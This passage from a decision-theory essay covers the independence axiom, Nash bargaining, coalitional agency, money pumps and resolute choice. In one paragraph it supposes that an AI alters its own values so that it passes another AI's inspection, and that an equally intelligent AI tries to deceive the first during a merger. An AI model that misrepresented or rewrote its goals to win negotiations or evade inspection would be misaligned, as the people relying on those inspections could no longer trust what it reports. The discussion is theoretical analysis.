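The first is larger whenever U(A) is larger than U(B), for any p below 1, so the best fallback cannot depend on p. But under the Nash solution it does, because the couple switch from Boston to Atlanta once the chance of California exceeds 1/9. At 10 per cent, the product is 0.106 for the plan ending in Atlanta and 0.110 for the plan ending in Boston. At 12 per cent, the products are 0.115 and 0.112. If the offer then fails to come, the two cases differ only in how likely it had been, so the couple's utilities have to depend on that probability.

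Such utilities do exist. If x is the place where the couple end up and L is the plan that took them there, let

V(x, L) = ½[u_Bob(x) × EU_Alice(L) + u_Alice(x) × EU_Bob(L)]

V multiplies each person's utility for the place by the utility the other person expected from the plan. The probability-weighted average of V over the results of L equals the Nash product. The table shows what V implies about living in Atlanta.

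| Chance of California beforehand | Couple's utility for ending up in Atlanta |
|---|---|
| none | 0.060 |
| 10 per cent | 0.085 |
| 80 per cent | 0.260 |

The couple would have the same house and neighbours in every row. Atlanta is worth more when California was likely, because Bob then expected more from the plan, which gives Alice's wishes more weight. This makes the couple's choices consistent, but it gives up the critic's aim of having them care only about events.

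The version of the view based on what would otherwise have happened also needs probabilities here, because the couple would have moved to California if the offer had come, whether the chance of the offer was 10 or 12 per cent. We could imagine 100 equally likely futures and count those in which the offer comes, but then we are just measuring the probability.

Bradley and Stefánsson's later paper includes probabilities explicitly. In their chance-sensitive utility theory, an outcome's value can depend on the lottery that produced it, as V does, and a chance of getting something can itself be a good. If a half chance of the item is worth 0.6 to each agent, a coin toss is worth 1.2 in total, while giving the item directly to one agent is worth 1. Bradley and Stefánsson cite independent evidence that people value chances this way. Many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds,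 which makes sense if each extra bit of chance is worth less than the last.

Their theory doesn't always favour equal odds. Suppose a chance q of getting the item is worth √q to Ann and q to Bob. The total is then highest when Ann has one chance in four, although both would benefit equally from the item.

### Does the axiom still rule anything out?

If utilities can depend on the lottery in any way at all, expected utility theory excludes no ranking of lotteries that numbers can represent. Let N(L) be the number that represents lottery L in such a ranking. If every outcome of L has utility N(L), the expected utility of L is also N(L), so an agent who follows the ranking maximises expected utility over outcomes of the form "x, as a result of L". This works for the Nash product, but equally well for an arbitrator who always wants to give the first agent a 70 per cent chance for some arbitrary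 reason. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that their theory may be too permissive without further constraints, which they leave for later work.

Broome raised this problem himself, with an example about transitivity that Filipović (2024) retells in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because choosing home over the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle unless we count staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one as different outcomes.

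Filipović contrasts him with Herb, an investor who only wants a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. His preferences are transitive too if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes. Splitting outcomes like this would make anyone's preferences transitive.

Broome answers that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice can justify a preference, but the other shares on offer can't justify one for someone who only wants a high return. An arbitrator's fondness for the number seven also doesn't create a new outcome, so he still violates independence. The arbitrator who tosses a fair coin doesn't violate it if it is rational to care whether people with equal claims had equal chances.

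Accepting this rule means giving up the idea, usually associated with David Hume, that preferences can be irrational only in combination. Filipović adds that the rule is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so if he had refused to climb one. To decide whether this feeling creates a new outcome, we must first decide whether it justifies a preference, which is what we wanted the rule to determine.

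The arbitrator's case has the same difficulty. Diamond thought a fair chance justifies a preference and Harsanyi thought it doesn't, so each could apply Broome's rule and keep his verdict on the toss. They would both accept independence and still disagree about fairness. That may be a more accurate account of their dispute, but it means nobody can use the axiom to settle it.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) offers another reply, that decision theory assumes we have already described everything that matters to the agent and provides no test of whether that description is legitimate. On this view, an arbitrator who really cares about the number seven is odd but consistent. The independence axiom can still reveal mistakes if a group decides what matters to it before it chooses, but not if the group adds a new distinction whenever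 it would otherwise violate the axiom.

Filipović thinks that attempts to restrict redescription leave the axioms either too permissive or unjustified. He suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that an axiom such as transitivity may apply in some domains and not in others. If we treat independence the same way, it could apply to a firm's investments but not to the division of a single item between equal claimants. But then the arbitrator has given up the axiom for decisions where fairness matters, as Diamond recommended.

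### Lotteries that cannot exist

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes that an agent can rank every lottery over its outcomes, at any odds. If "Bob gets the kidney after a fair toss with Ann" is an outcome, there must be a lottery that yields it for certain, and another that yields it with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise destroys the kidney. Neither lottery can exist, because Ann has no chance of getting the kidney in either. Yet the theorem uses lotteries like these to measure utilities, as it did with the traveller's utility for Bangkok. Broome recognised this difficulty, which arises from what he calls the rectangular field assumption.

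We could treat the impossible lotteries as thought experiments, since people can have preferences about things that cannot happen, but then valuing a fair toss can conflict with the Pareto principle. In the original example, both agents care only about who ends up with the item, so each is indifferent between the first agent getting it after a fair toss and getting it by favour. If the group has to compare these two results as certainties, the Pareto principle requires it to be indifferent too, and it can no longer value the toss.

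To avoid this, we have to say that a fair chance is good for the second agent even if he doesn't care about it. Bradley and Stefánsson hold that having a chance is good for a person whether or not she prefers it. The group then respects what is good for its members, which may differ from what they want. A hospital could reasonably treat its patients this way. It is harder to see how an AI that only wants staples would benefit from having had a chance to make them and lost.

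The other reply is to use Jeffrey's theory, which doesn't require preferences over impossible combinations. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that an agent maximises desirability if its preferences satisfy averaging and a few other conditions. The group can then value a fair toss without comparing its results as if each were certain. However, the proof of Harsanyi's theorem given earlier no longer works, because it relies on the same outcome appearing in different lotteries. If an outcome includes the chances that led to it, the first agent winning a prize in a toss is a different outcome from the first agent receiving it for certain.

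## The view that a group is a decision procedure and has no preferences

The three positions so far assume that the group has preferences, but disagree about what those preferences may be like. A fourth position is that only the members have preferences. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob wants to live in Boston, but "the couple" doesn't want anything. It is a way for two people to decide where to live. The independence axiom restricts preferences, so it doesn't apply to the couple.

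### Buchanan's argument

The economist James Buchanan took this position in 1954, in response to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow required a society to rank its options as consistently as a rational person does, and majority voting cannot guarantee that. Suppose three partners in a firm vote on where to put their office. One ranks the sites A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the firm's ranking is circular.

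Buchanan answered that only individuals have values and pursue ends, so it makes no sense to ask whether a society is rational. Each partner has a consistent ranking, and nobody holds the circular ranking. He even saw some merit in shifting majorities, because a group can try one option and replace it later, and no majority gets its way permanently.

The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) traces this view to Buchanan's method. He assumed that people are the same in politics as in markets, and modelled democratic politics as an exchange in which each party tries to improve their own position. In *The Calculus of Consent*, he and Gordon Tullock therefore asked when individuals would find it worthwhile to act collectively, and what constitution they would adopt if they did. The chapter *Individual Rationality in Social Choice* sets "social rationality" aside and starts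 from the individual. They objected that theories that begin with the group's goals presume that everyone shares them, and so offer little guidance when people want different things.

Arrow's theorem concerns voting, but the argument also applies to the coin toss. Two people who toss a coin for an item would each rather have it outright, so neither has violated the independence axiom.

That defence works only when the members decide for themselves. The arbitrator and the mother with one treat are individuals choosing on behalf of others, and they do prefer the toss. The defence also applies only to the strict sense of coherence. Even if a firm has no preferences, its partners can still pay for three moves and end up back in their original office.

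### Why members might bargain over procedures

A similar idea, called coalitional agency, has appeared in discussions of AI. The post *Coalitional agency* sets out an early version, which treats an agent's goals as members of a coalition that bargain with one another, and describes people, companies and countries in the same way. The United States, for example, began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since. A fuller version from 2025 argues that if a group of expected-utility maximisers merged, they should agree on a procedure for making decisions and each keep their own utility function.

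The case for this view rests on practical obstacles to using a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The loser of a coin toss has reason to break the deal. Members also can't foresee all the decisions they will face, so they can't bargain in advance over a complete plan. And they can't see each other's utilities, so they have to ask each other, and some may lie.

Suppose Alice and Bob have a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla. Alice values the chocolate half at 80 and the vanilla half at 20, out of 100 for the whole cake. Bob values them at 60 and 40. A rule that maximises the sum of reported values gives Alice the chocolate, worth 80 to her, and Bob the vanilla, worth 40 to him. But if Bob claims that his values are 81 and 19, the rule gives him the chocolate. The true value of his share rises from 40 to 60, while Alice's falls from 80 to 20. Rescaling everyone's utilities to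 the same range doesn't help, because Bob's false report also adds up to 100.

Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible if each member does best by following it honestly. Under the 2025 proposal, members who can't guarantee each other's honesty should choose such a procedure. They might give each member sole charge of one type of decision, let the members vote, or pick a member at random to decide. These procedures also give members some control over problems nobody foresaw when they made the agreement.

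### What "I cut, you choose" guarantees

The proposal's main example is a method of dividing a cake in which one person cuts it in two and the other chooses a piece. Alice cuts and doesn't know Bob's tastes. If she cuts between the flavours, Bob might take the chocolate and leave her a piece worth 20 to her. To be safe, she has to cut two pieces worth 50 each to her. Bob then takes the piece he prefers, which must be worth at least 50 to him. Each can therefore be sure of getting at least half the cake's value, as they value it, whatever the other does, and neither has to reveal a utility function.

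However, many different cuts produce two pieces that Alice values at 50 each, and some are wasteful. The table compares two of these cuts with other ways of dividing the cake.

| Division | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cuts across both flavours, so the pieces are identical | 50 | 50 |
| Alice puts 5/8 of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other | 50 | 62.5 |
| Alice gets 70 per cent of the chocolate, Bob gets the rest of the cake | 56 | 58 |
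| Nash solution: Alice gets 5/6 of the chocolate, Bob gets the rest of the cake | 66.7 | 50 |
| Largest sum: Alice gets the chocolate, Bob gets the vanilla | 80 | 40 |

Alice and Bob both do worse with identical pieces than with the division in the third row. Alice has no reason to avoid cutting identical pieces, because every safe cut gives her 50 and she doesn't know which would suit Bob. The cut in the second row wastes nothing, but Bob gets all the benefit of their different tastes.

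The method is also less incentive-compatible than its reputation suggests. Bob's best strategy is to choose the piece he likes more. Alice can guarantee herself at least half by cutting honestly, but if she learns Bob's tastes, she can do better by putting slightly less than 5/6 of the chocolate in one piece. Bob will then take the other piece, which is worth just over 50 to him, and leave her with one worth almost 66.7 to her.

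### Markets, auctions and votes

Most decisions don't resemble dividing a cake, so the proposal suggests a different mechanism for each part of decision-making.

For predictions, it suggests a market in which members trade shares that pay 1 if some event happens. A member who thinks the event has an 80 per cent chance expects to gain 0.2 by buying a share at 0.6, and her purchases push the price up. Members gain or lose influence over prices according to how well they predict. If the group averaged its members' forecasts instead, a member could exaggerate to pull the average her way without losing anything.

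Choosing actions needs a different method, because a plan usually fails unless one member controls all of its parts. The proposal would therefore auction the right to carry out a plan. The winner pays its bid and collects any reward the plan earns, so a member who exaggerates a plan's value will lose by doing so. One critic replied that a member might still overbid to mislead the others and profit later.

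A market in values could not pay out, because no later event can show whose values were right. For values, the proposal therefore uses random ballots, where each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If two members with one vote each want the same item, a fair coin toss decides who gets it. Members can also trade votes. Suppose each gets 1 from their own favourite, 0 from the other's, and 0.6 from a compromise. Voting for their favourites gives each an expected 0.5, so both gain by switching to the compromise. But a member who expects such bargaining has a reason to start from an extreme position, to win concessions for giving it up.

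Much of this is conjecture. Researchers had already studied prediction markets, auctions of this kind and random ballots separately. The proposal adds the unproven hypothesis that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this combination. The best support for it is Critch's theorem, under which members who disagree about the facts will want to bet their influence on who is right, much as traders bet money. But that theorem assumes that the members can build a machine they both trust, and coalitional agency was meant to avoid that assumption.

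### Building a successor together

Critics object that procedures are inefficient. If one spouse decides which jobs the couple take and the other decides where they live, they could end up with a job in one city and a house in another. Both would be better off with a consistent plan. Critch showed that efficient plans maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

The proposal's defender accepts that such a plan would be better but asks who would carry it out. One spouse could make every decision and give full weight to her partner's wishes, but her partner would have to trust her to keep doing so. Most people would rather keep some power and put up with some inconsistency, as countries do when they accept democracy's inefficiencies.

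Agents that can inspect each other's programs might not face this choice. One critic described how two AIs could jointly supervise the construction of a new machine, so that both see exactly which program it will run. The old AIs then hand over their resources to it and shut down. An AI that loses a coin toss cannot go back on the result after it has shut down, and the old AIs need no further trust in each other if their successor maximises an agreed sum.

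The reply is that the method requires goals that both sides can read. If an AI's goals lie inside a neural network that nobody can interpret, watching someone copy the network shows which program will run but not what it will try to do. Companies merge fairly easily because maximising shareholder value is a simple, legible goal, and royal marriages could unite countries because a dynasty's interests are simpler than a nation's. Another participant in the debate warned that if agents with simple goals can merge more easily, everyone else will be under pressure to simplify their goals before they understand them.

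Inspection may also reward misrepresentation. Bob falsely claimed to value the chocolate at 81. If he knows that Alice will inspect his program, he could first change his tastes to make the claim true. He would then pass the inspection and get the chocolate, which his former self valued at 60, instead of vanilla worth 40. To prevent this, the AIs would have to establish what each had wanted before negotiations began, perhaps from records of how their developers trained them. Critics thought a very intelligent AI could do this well. The proposal's defender doubted it, because an equally intelligent AI would be trying to deceive the first.

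A theorem in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* covers players who can promise to reveal their private information on condition that the others keep their side of the bargain. In equilibrium, they can reach any feasible result that gives each player at least what they could secure alone, given their own information. They reveal what they know and carry out the agreed actions, and if anyone deviates, the others withhold their information and punish them. Without conditional disclosure, the result must also be incentive-compatible. If Alice and Bob could check each other's tastes, they could therefore agree on 56 and 58, and the main reason for preferring a procedure such as cutting and choosing would disappear.

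The power to make binding commitments also creates risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, warns that several parties might each commit to demands that cannot all be met.

### ROSE and the word "independence"

Members still have to choose among procedures, and the 2025 proposal suggests using a bargaining solution such as Nash's. It also cites a newer solution called ROSE as a possible clue. According to the proposal, ROSE abandons the independence axiom, as the defence of Alice and Bob does, but the posts that develop ROSE don't support that claim.

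ROSE came from an attempt to stop players from gaining by making threats in bargaining. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous Diffractor, describes a flaw in an earlier solution, the cooperation/competition (CoCo) value. The CoCo value applies to games in which the players can pay each other. They choose the actions that produce the most money in total, then divide it according to how they would do if each tried to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. Under this rule, a player who acquires a costless way to do the other $1,000 of harm can demand $500 for not using it.

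The CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies a certain set of conditions, so a solution that resists threats has to drop one of them. Diffractor drops action monotonicity, the condition that gaining an extra action never leaves a player worse off. The game of Chicken shows why. Two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, the one who goes straight gets $3 and the other gets $1. If both swerve, they get $2 each, and if they crash, they get nothing.

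Suppose Alice's car has no steering wheel, so only Bob has a choice. In such cases, ROSE gives him what he would get from the action that is best for him, and gives Alice the rest of the largest possible total. Bob's best action is to swerve, so he gets $1 and she gets $3. If Alice's car has a steering wheel, the drivers are in the same position and ROSE gives them $2 each, so having the option to swerve costs Alice a dollar. Under the CoCo value, each driver gets $2 either way.

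Under the same rule, Bob gains no advantage by threatening to fire a weapon if firing it would gain him nothing, because having the weapon doesn't improve his best action. The rule can also look harsh. If Bob has baked a loaf that he would otherwise throw away, he can expect barely a cent for it, however hungry Alice is. To cover his costs, he has to agree on a price before he bakes.

Diffractor's series questions IIA, which is a different condition from the independence axiom despite the similar name. Its complaint is much like Nakamura's. Under IIA, the result would stay the same even if Alice lost every option she might have offered to give up in return for a concession. *Coalitional agency* is more accurate than the later proposal. It states that ROSE rejects action monotonicity, and calls this only "somewhat analogous" to rejecting the independence axiom. Even so, a reader pointed out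 that the post had confused the axiom with IIA.

When the players can pay each other, ROSE has them choose the actions with the largest expected total, and a rule that maximises an expected total satisfies the independence axiom. With one indivisible item and no money, ROSE selects the even coin toss, which breaks the axiom. Any solution that picks a single point, treats the two agents alike and wastes nothing must break the axiom in this case, so the violation is not due to ROSE giving up action monotonicity.

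### Is a procedure one agent?

A committee can sign a lease whether or not it has preferences, and in that sense a procedure is one decision-maker. But theorists usually have a stronger reason for calling something an agent. *Why Subagents?* describes the theorems behind it, which show, under various assumptions, that a system wastes resources or can be exploited unless it maximises some utility function. A procedure without a utility function has to avoid those losses in some other way, for example by making no change unless every member agrees to it.

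Defenders of coalitional agency also want to attribute beliefs and goals to a group. Its beliefs would be the prices in its prediction market, and its goals would be the results of its votes. The prices may well serve as beliefs, but the results of votes are less promising as goals.

Two people who settle everything by random ballot can end up with an even coin toss without preferring it as a pair. Suppose Alice and Bob both want a single item. If they vote between giving it to Alice and giving it to Bob, each has an even chance of getting it. If they vote between giving it to Alice and tossing a coin for it, Alice votes for herself and Bob votes for the toss. Half the time her ballot is drawn and she gets the item, and half the time they toss for it, so she gets it three times in four. An arbitrator who preferred the toss would have chosen it in both cases.

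This violates IIA. An even chance for each was available in both votes, and the second vote removed only lotteries that favour Bob, none of which the first vote had selected. No ranking that puts the even toss first can produce both results. Whoever decides what Alice and Bob vote on can therefore change their odds, even though they have equal votes.

Another critic argued that coalitions are unnecessary, because a single agent can decide to consult others and commit to acting on their answer. The reply compared this to describing a company as a web of contracts between individuals. That description may be accurate, but it is easier to talk about the company's personnel policy, and struggles over that policy are hard to understand by looking at one contract at a time. Buchanan could accept this, since a company can be a useful unit to study without wanting anything. But an outsider who wants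 to make a deal with Alice and Bob has to work out what their procedure would do with her offer, rather than simply ask what the pair would accept. The result may depend on which alternatives she presents with the offer.

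## What breaking the axiom costs when choices come in sequence

A group that makes its choices one after another can end up paying for something it could have had for free, even if it has no preferences of its own. Such a group is incoherent in the weaker sense as well as the strict one, which is more serious than violating an axiom. Alice and Bob are a good test case because their ranking of Atlanta and Boston depends on whether they might move to California.

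### The money pump

Alice and Bob choose Atlanta as their fallback because it has the higher Nash product, 0.230 to 0.180. Then they learn that Bob has no offer. If they compare the cities again, Boston has the higher product, 0.100 to 0.060. Suppose that changing their booking lowers each one's utility by 0.01. Boston now gives Bob 0.49 and Alice 0.19, and the product of 0.093 is still higher than Atlanta's 0.060, so they switch. They could have avoided this loss by choosing Boston as their fallback at the start.

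In this version they lose only if the offer doesn't come. An exploiter can make the loss certain by starting them off with a booking in Boston. They will each pay 0.01 to change the fallback to Atlanta, because the new plan scores 0.219 even after the fee. If the offer doesn't come, they will each pay another 0.01 to change back to the booking they started with. If it does come, they have each paid 0.01 for a fallback they don't need. Either way, both would have been better off refusing every trade.

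The arbitrator with one item can do much worse. Suppose each coin toss carries a 10 per cent risk of destroying the item. Once the coin has landed, giving the item to the winner has a Nash product of 0, while another toss has a product of 0.45², or about 0.2. If she ignores earlier tosses when choosing, she will keep tossing, and after 20 tosses the item has only a 12 per cent chance of having survived. Epstein and Segal's milder rule, with λ at 1/2, also makes her keep tossing whenever the risk per toss is below about 18 per cent.

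### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In these examples the group is naive, meaning it picks the best plan at each step without asking whether it will carry the plan out. Two well-known alternatives are a sophisticated group, which predicts its later choices and plans around them, and a resolute group, which chooses the best plan at the start and keeps to it.

To compare them, suppose Alice and Bob already have a plan ending in Atlanta. They can give up 0.01 each now to make it binding. If they don't, and no offer comes, they can give up 0.01 each to switch to Boston.

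| Way of choosing | What the couple does | Bob expects | Alice expects | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays to switch if there is no offer | 0.898 | 0.198 | 0.178 |
| Sophisticated | Pays now to make Atlanta binding | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.219 |
| Resolute | Keeps to Atlanta and pays nothing | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.230 |

The naive couple sees no point in binding itself and later switches, so both members expect less than the 0.90 and 0.20 they would have had from planning on Boston. The sophisticated couple knows it would switch and gives something up to prevent it. Both its members do worse than those in the resolute couple, which follows the same plan without giving anything up.

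*On The Independence Axiom* claims that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps because they never form a plan they will abandon. This holds against the exploiter who started with a booking in Boston, because a sophisticated couple would refuse his first trade, knowing that it would switch back. But in the case shown in the table, the couple pays for protection against its own future choice, and the seller collects the fee whether or not the offer comes.

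That leaves resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in a 1990 book. The mother with one treat is resolute when she refuses her son a second toss. Like her, a resolute Alice and Bob take account of what can no longer happen, and go to Atlanta because Bob might have gone to California.

### Choosing without updating

The online defence of Alice and Bob goes further by letting them follow a plan they never made. Such a couple is updateless, meaning that whatever it learns, it follows the policy that is best under its initial probabilities. The couple uses news to work out which part of the policy applies, but it still counts the worlds that the news has ruled out when it evaluates the policy.

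This couple would refuse to pay a penny to move from Atlanta to Boston, because Atlanta is part of the best policy. If California had never been possible, it would have paid. One reader of the defence asked what it can mean to prefer Boston while refusing to move there. An updateless couple ranks policies, not the two cities by themselves, so two couples with the same options today can choose differently if they had different prospects last month.

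The couple therefore has to decide when its history starts. Suppose that a year ago Alice had an even chance of a job in Denver, worth 1 to her and 0.20 to Bob, and would have taken it. She didn't get it, and Bob's chance of California came up only because they stayed. Atlanta is the better fallback if we count from last month, but Boston is better if we count from a year ago, because the policy ending in Boston then has a product of 0.330 and the policy ending in Atlanta has 0.326. The longer history includes Alice's own good chance, so she has less claim to compensation for Bob's.

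Any starting date looks arbitrary, since we could always draw a larger decision tree that begins earlier. Starting at the beginning of time would avoid the choice, but Alice and Bob probably had no expectations before it was settled that they would exist.

### A dilemma for the resolute couple

Defenders of the independence axiom ask what the resolute couple prefers when it leaves for Atlanta. If it prefers Boston, it is choosing the option it likes less, which seems irrational even if the plan was good when the couple made it. If it prefers Atlanta, it has changed its preferences to fit the plan. The new preferences avoid the money pump, but that does not defend the old ones. If the couple had to abandon its old preferences to stop losing money, the money pump argument against them seems to be right.

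The couple might say that it can't deviate from a plan once it has adopted it. But then adopting the plan binds the couple, which is an option the original problem didn't contain, and somebody could charge for it, as in the table. Or the couple might say that it cares about keeping to its plans. Critics reply that a past decision gives no reason to act once the reasons for it have gone. Someone who refuses a trade only because it would complete a money pump is worrying about a sunk cost.

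An updateless couple denies that it ever preferred Boston after the bad news. It has ranked complete policies all along, so it neither acts against its preferences nor changes them. This position is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks outcomes that can no longer happen are irrelevant, because whether they matter is the point in dispute.

The dilemma is weaker against a couple than against one person. Someone who breaks a resolution lets down only a past self, but if Bob breaks an agreement to go to Atlanta, he lets down Alice, who accepted a plan that favoured him in the likelier case because it favoured her in the other. That gives Bob a reason to go even though he wants to live in Boston, and people often keep promises for such reasons. This doesn't help the updateless couple that never discussed a fallback, because Bob made no promise.

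### When fair choices make everyone's prospects worse

The couple gets into trouble by making a plan and later abandoning it. A related argument against ex ante prioritarianism shows that a fair group can do badly even if it never makes a plan. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The ex ante version applies a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root, to each person's expected well-being and adds the results. If the function is the logarithm, the sum is the logarithm of the Nash product (with the disagreement point at 0), so the argument applies to the Nash product too.

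Suppose a coin toss decides which of two choices a group will face:

- After heads, it can give Alice and Bob 10 each, or give Alice 17 and Bob 5.
- After tails, it can give them 10 each, or give Alice 5 and Bob 17.

The equal division has a product of 100 and the unequal one has a product of 85, so the group divides equally whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, each member therefore expects 10, but would expect 11 if the group always chose the unequal division. The group's choices make both members' prospects worse, although each choice is fair and involves no risk. If the group can also use lotteries after the toss, each member expects about 10.3, which is still less than 11.

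We can construct a case like this for any function that rises more and more slowly. There is always some loss to one person that outweighs a slightly larger gain to another, and if a coin toss decides who gains and who loses, both will welcome the exchange beforehand. This removes much of the advantage that ex ante prioritarianism has over the ex post version, which applies the function to final well-being and then averages. The ex post version can lower everyone's expected well-being in a single decision, while the ex ante version can do so only over a sequence of decisions.

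The group could always choose the unequal division. One might object that this isn't a real option, because the group knows it won't follow through, but only the rule we are assessing stops it. A resolute group, which judges whole policies from before the toss and sticks to its choice, can expect 11 for each member. After heads, it must then give Alice 17 and Bob 5, even though it could give them 10 each. Its members must also judge from the same moment. If Alice decides after heads, Bob decides after tails, and each judges from the moment of their own decision, they will both divide equally and expect 10 again.

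Prioritarians would find it hard to accept knowingly favouring the better-off person, since the point of their view is to give priority to the worse off. A group that uses the Nash solution to reach agreements can accept it more easily, because Bob would have agreed to the unequal policy before the toss, when it gave him as good a chance of the 17 as Alice had.

### Fixing the weights

Alice and Bob can also accept the second half of the dilemma and openly change their preferences when they make the plan. As defenders of the weighted sum suggest, they use the Nash solution once and then keep the weights it implies. For the plan ending in Atlanta, those weights are 1/0.82 for Bob and 1/0.28 for Alice.

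If the offer doesn't come, the scores are

Atlanta: 0.10/0.82 + 0.60/0.28 ≈ 2.27

Boston: 0.50/0.82 + 0.20/0.28 ≈ 1.32

The couple goes to Atlanta because it now prefers to. It won't pay to switch, and it doesn't need to think about California, because the two weights already reflect Bob's good prospects. Once the couple fixes those weights, it is an expected-utility maximiser and coherent in the strict sense. The same method works for the group that faced the coin toss. At the policy that gives each member 11, the weights are equal, so after heads the group chooses a total of 22 over a total of 20.

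The weights are reliable only for the choices that were open when the couple set them. Alice and Bob had already agreed that Bob would take the job, so they compared only fallbacks. If the offer comes and they use the weights to reconsider the job, California scores 1.93, less than Atlanta, so Bob would turn the offer down. To avoid this, they must either treat the job as settled or bargain over it too. If they bargain over everything at once, the Nash solution is to go to Atlanta if there is no offer, and to California with a probability of about 87 per cent if there is one. Alice's weight is then 2.25 times Bob's.

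At that ratio California and Atlanta tie, so the weights give the couple no reason to carry out the 87 per cent lottery. Fixed weights replace willpower only when there is no tie, so the couple has to draw lots when it makes the agreement and record the result along with the weights. The arbitrator has the same problem with equal weights. After the toss she is indifferent between the agents, and she would give the item to the loser if that brought even a tiny extra benefit.

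### Before or after the news

*Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) shows why the group needs fixed weights if it doesn't want its results to depend on when it decides. Its theorem concerns rules that select a point from each feasible set of utilities. The sets are convex, as Nash's are, and comprehensive, which means that if the members can reach some utilities, they can also reach lower ones. A rule that is linear and always selects a Pareto-optimal point must be utilitarian, which here means that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities with the same weights for every set.

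Linearity is the condition about timing. If the group will face the set S with probability p and the set T otherwise, and F is the rule, it requires that

F(pS + (1 − p)T) = pF(S) + (1 − p)F(T)

The set on the left contains the expected utilities the members could reach by agreeing on a plan now. The right-hand side is what they can expect if they wait for the news and then apply the rule. Linearity requires the two to be equal.

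The Nash solution doesn't meet this condition. If Alice and Bob settle their fallback in advance, Bob expects 0.82 and Alice expects 0.28. If they wait and no offer comes, the Nash solution is a lottery between the cities that gives each 0.35. Waiting therefore gives Bob an expectation of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.87 and Alice 0.23, so Bob will want to wait and Alice will want to settle today. In the coin-toss example, both members would want to settle early.

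Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with concavity, which requires only that nobody does worse by settling early than by waiting. Concavity, Pareto optimality and Nash's IIA together leave two kinds of rule: utilitarian rules, and egalitarian rules, which equalise the members' gains on some common scale. The Nash solution satisfies Pareto optimality and IIA but is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it must violate concavity, as it does when Bob gains from waiting. The theorems cover rules that depend only on the feasible set, so they apply to the Nash solution when the disagreement point stays the same, as it does here. If news also changes what the members would get without an agreement, they have another reason to disagree about timing.

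Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) studied groups of two members, requiring only that no feasible point be better for both than the chosen one. They showed that the linear rules are then exactly the utilitarian rules that break ties in an egalitarian way. So to make the timing irrelevant, the group needs a suitable way to break ties as well as fixed weights.

Peitler mentions that Baris published a version of the first theorem in 2018 for rules that don't depend on the scale of each member's utility, and that it leads to relative utilitarianism. Relative utilitarianism gives the same result before and after the news if each member's maximum is the same in every problem the group might face. Alice's and Bob's maxima vary between problems, which is why rescaling over the menu reversed their choice.

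These results show that a group can't keep reusing the Nash solution as news arrives and expect the same results as if it had settled everything at the start. They don't show that the solution is unfair or that a group shouldn't use it. If the group uses the solution once and then keeps the weights, its later choices no longer depend on when it makes them, but the weights still depend on when it bargained. Alice and Bob get weights of 1/0.82 and 1/0.28 if they bargain before the news, and equal weights if they bargain after hearing that there is no offer. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either date, and it even allows a rule that gives one member nearly all the weight.

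### Surprises and departures

Fixed weights work best when the members can list everything that might happen. Suppose Alice and Bob have fixed theirs, and they then unexpectedly get an offer of a house in Lisbon, worth 3 to Alice and nothing to Bob. With the weights from the plan ending in Atlanta, Lisbon scores 10.7 and the couple moves there. Bob accepted those weights because he expected to gain from California, and he never agreed to a move that is worth nothing to him. If the couple had foreseen a 10 per cent chance of moving to Lisbon, Alice's expected gain would have roughly doubled and her weight roughly halved.

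The couple could bargain again whenever something unforeseen happens, but then they would be changing the weights in response to news, and anyone who can spring surprises on them can exploit that. An updateless couple would ask what it would have agreed to if it had thought of Lisbon in time. The answer depends on how likely Lisbon would have seemed, and nobody ever gave Lisbon a probability.

Keeping to a plan also requires everyone to stay. Bob's utility in Atlanta is 0.10, above the disagreement point of 0. But suppose that by the time the bad news comes, he could live alone in Boston with a utility of 0.30. He would then stay only if his commitment to the plan outweighed that gain. The couple's utility function still ranks Atlanta first, but it no longer determines what Bob does once he has left. Alice could persuade him to stay by giving his wishes more weight, but the weighted sum could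 select Boston only if his weight rose from about a third of hers to at least equal hers. If she foresees this, she will not count on Atlanta when they make the plan, and she may ask for something else in return for agreeing to California, such as a deposit that Bob loses if he leaves.

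## Whether fair groups can be combined into larger fair groups

Suppose Alice and Bob stay together and later go into business with a friend, Carol. The partnership could treat all three as separate partners, or treat the couple as one party and Carol as the other. Defenders of geometric rationality hoped the choice would make no difference, because the same rule would work for a couple, a firm and a country. Under some rules, the choice makes almost no difference.

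### Combining scores

Let a, b and c be the gains that Alice, Bob and Carol expect from a plan. A couple that gives its members equal weight scores the plan at a^(1/2) × b^(1/2). If the partnership then gives the couple and Carol equal weight, its score is

(a^(1/2) × b^(1/2))^(1/2) × c^(1/2) = a^(1/4) × b^(1/4) × c^(1/2)

A weighted geometric mean of weighted geometric means is therefore another weighted geometric mean. Each person's final weight is their weight in the group multiplied by the group's weight in the whole, and this holds for any number of levels. If the partners want equal weights for all three people, they must give the couple a weight of 2/3.

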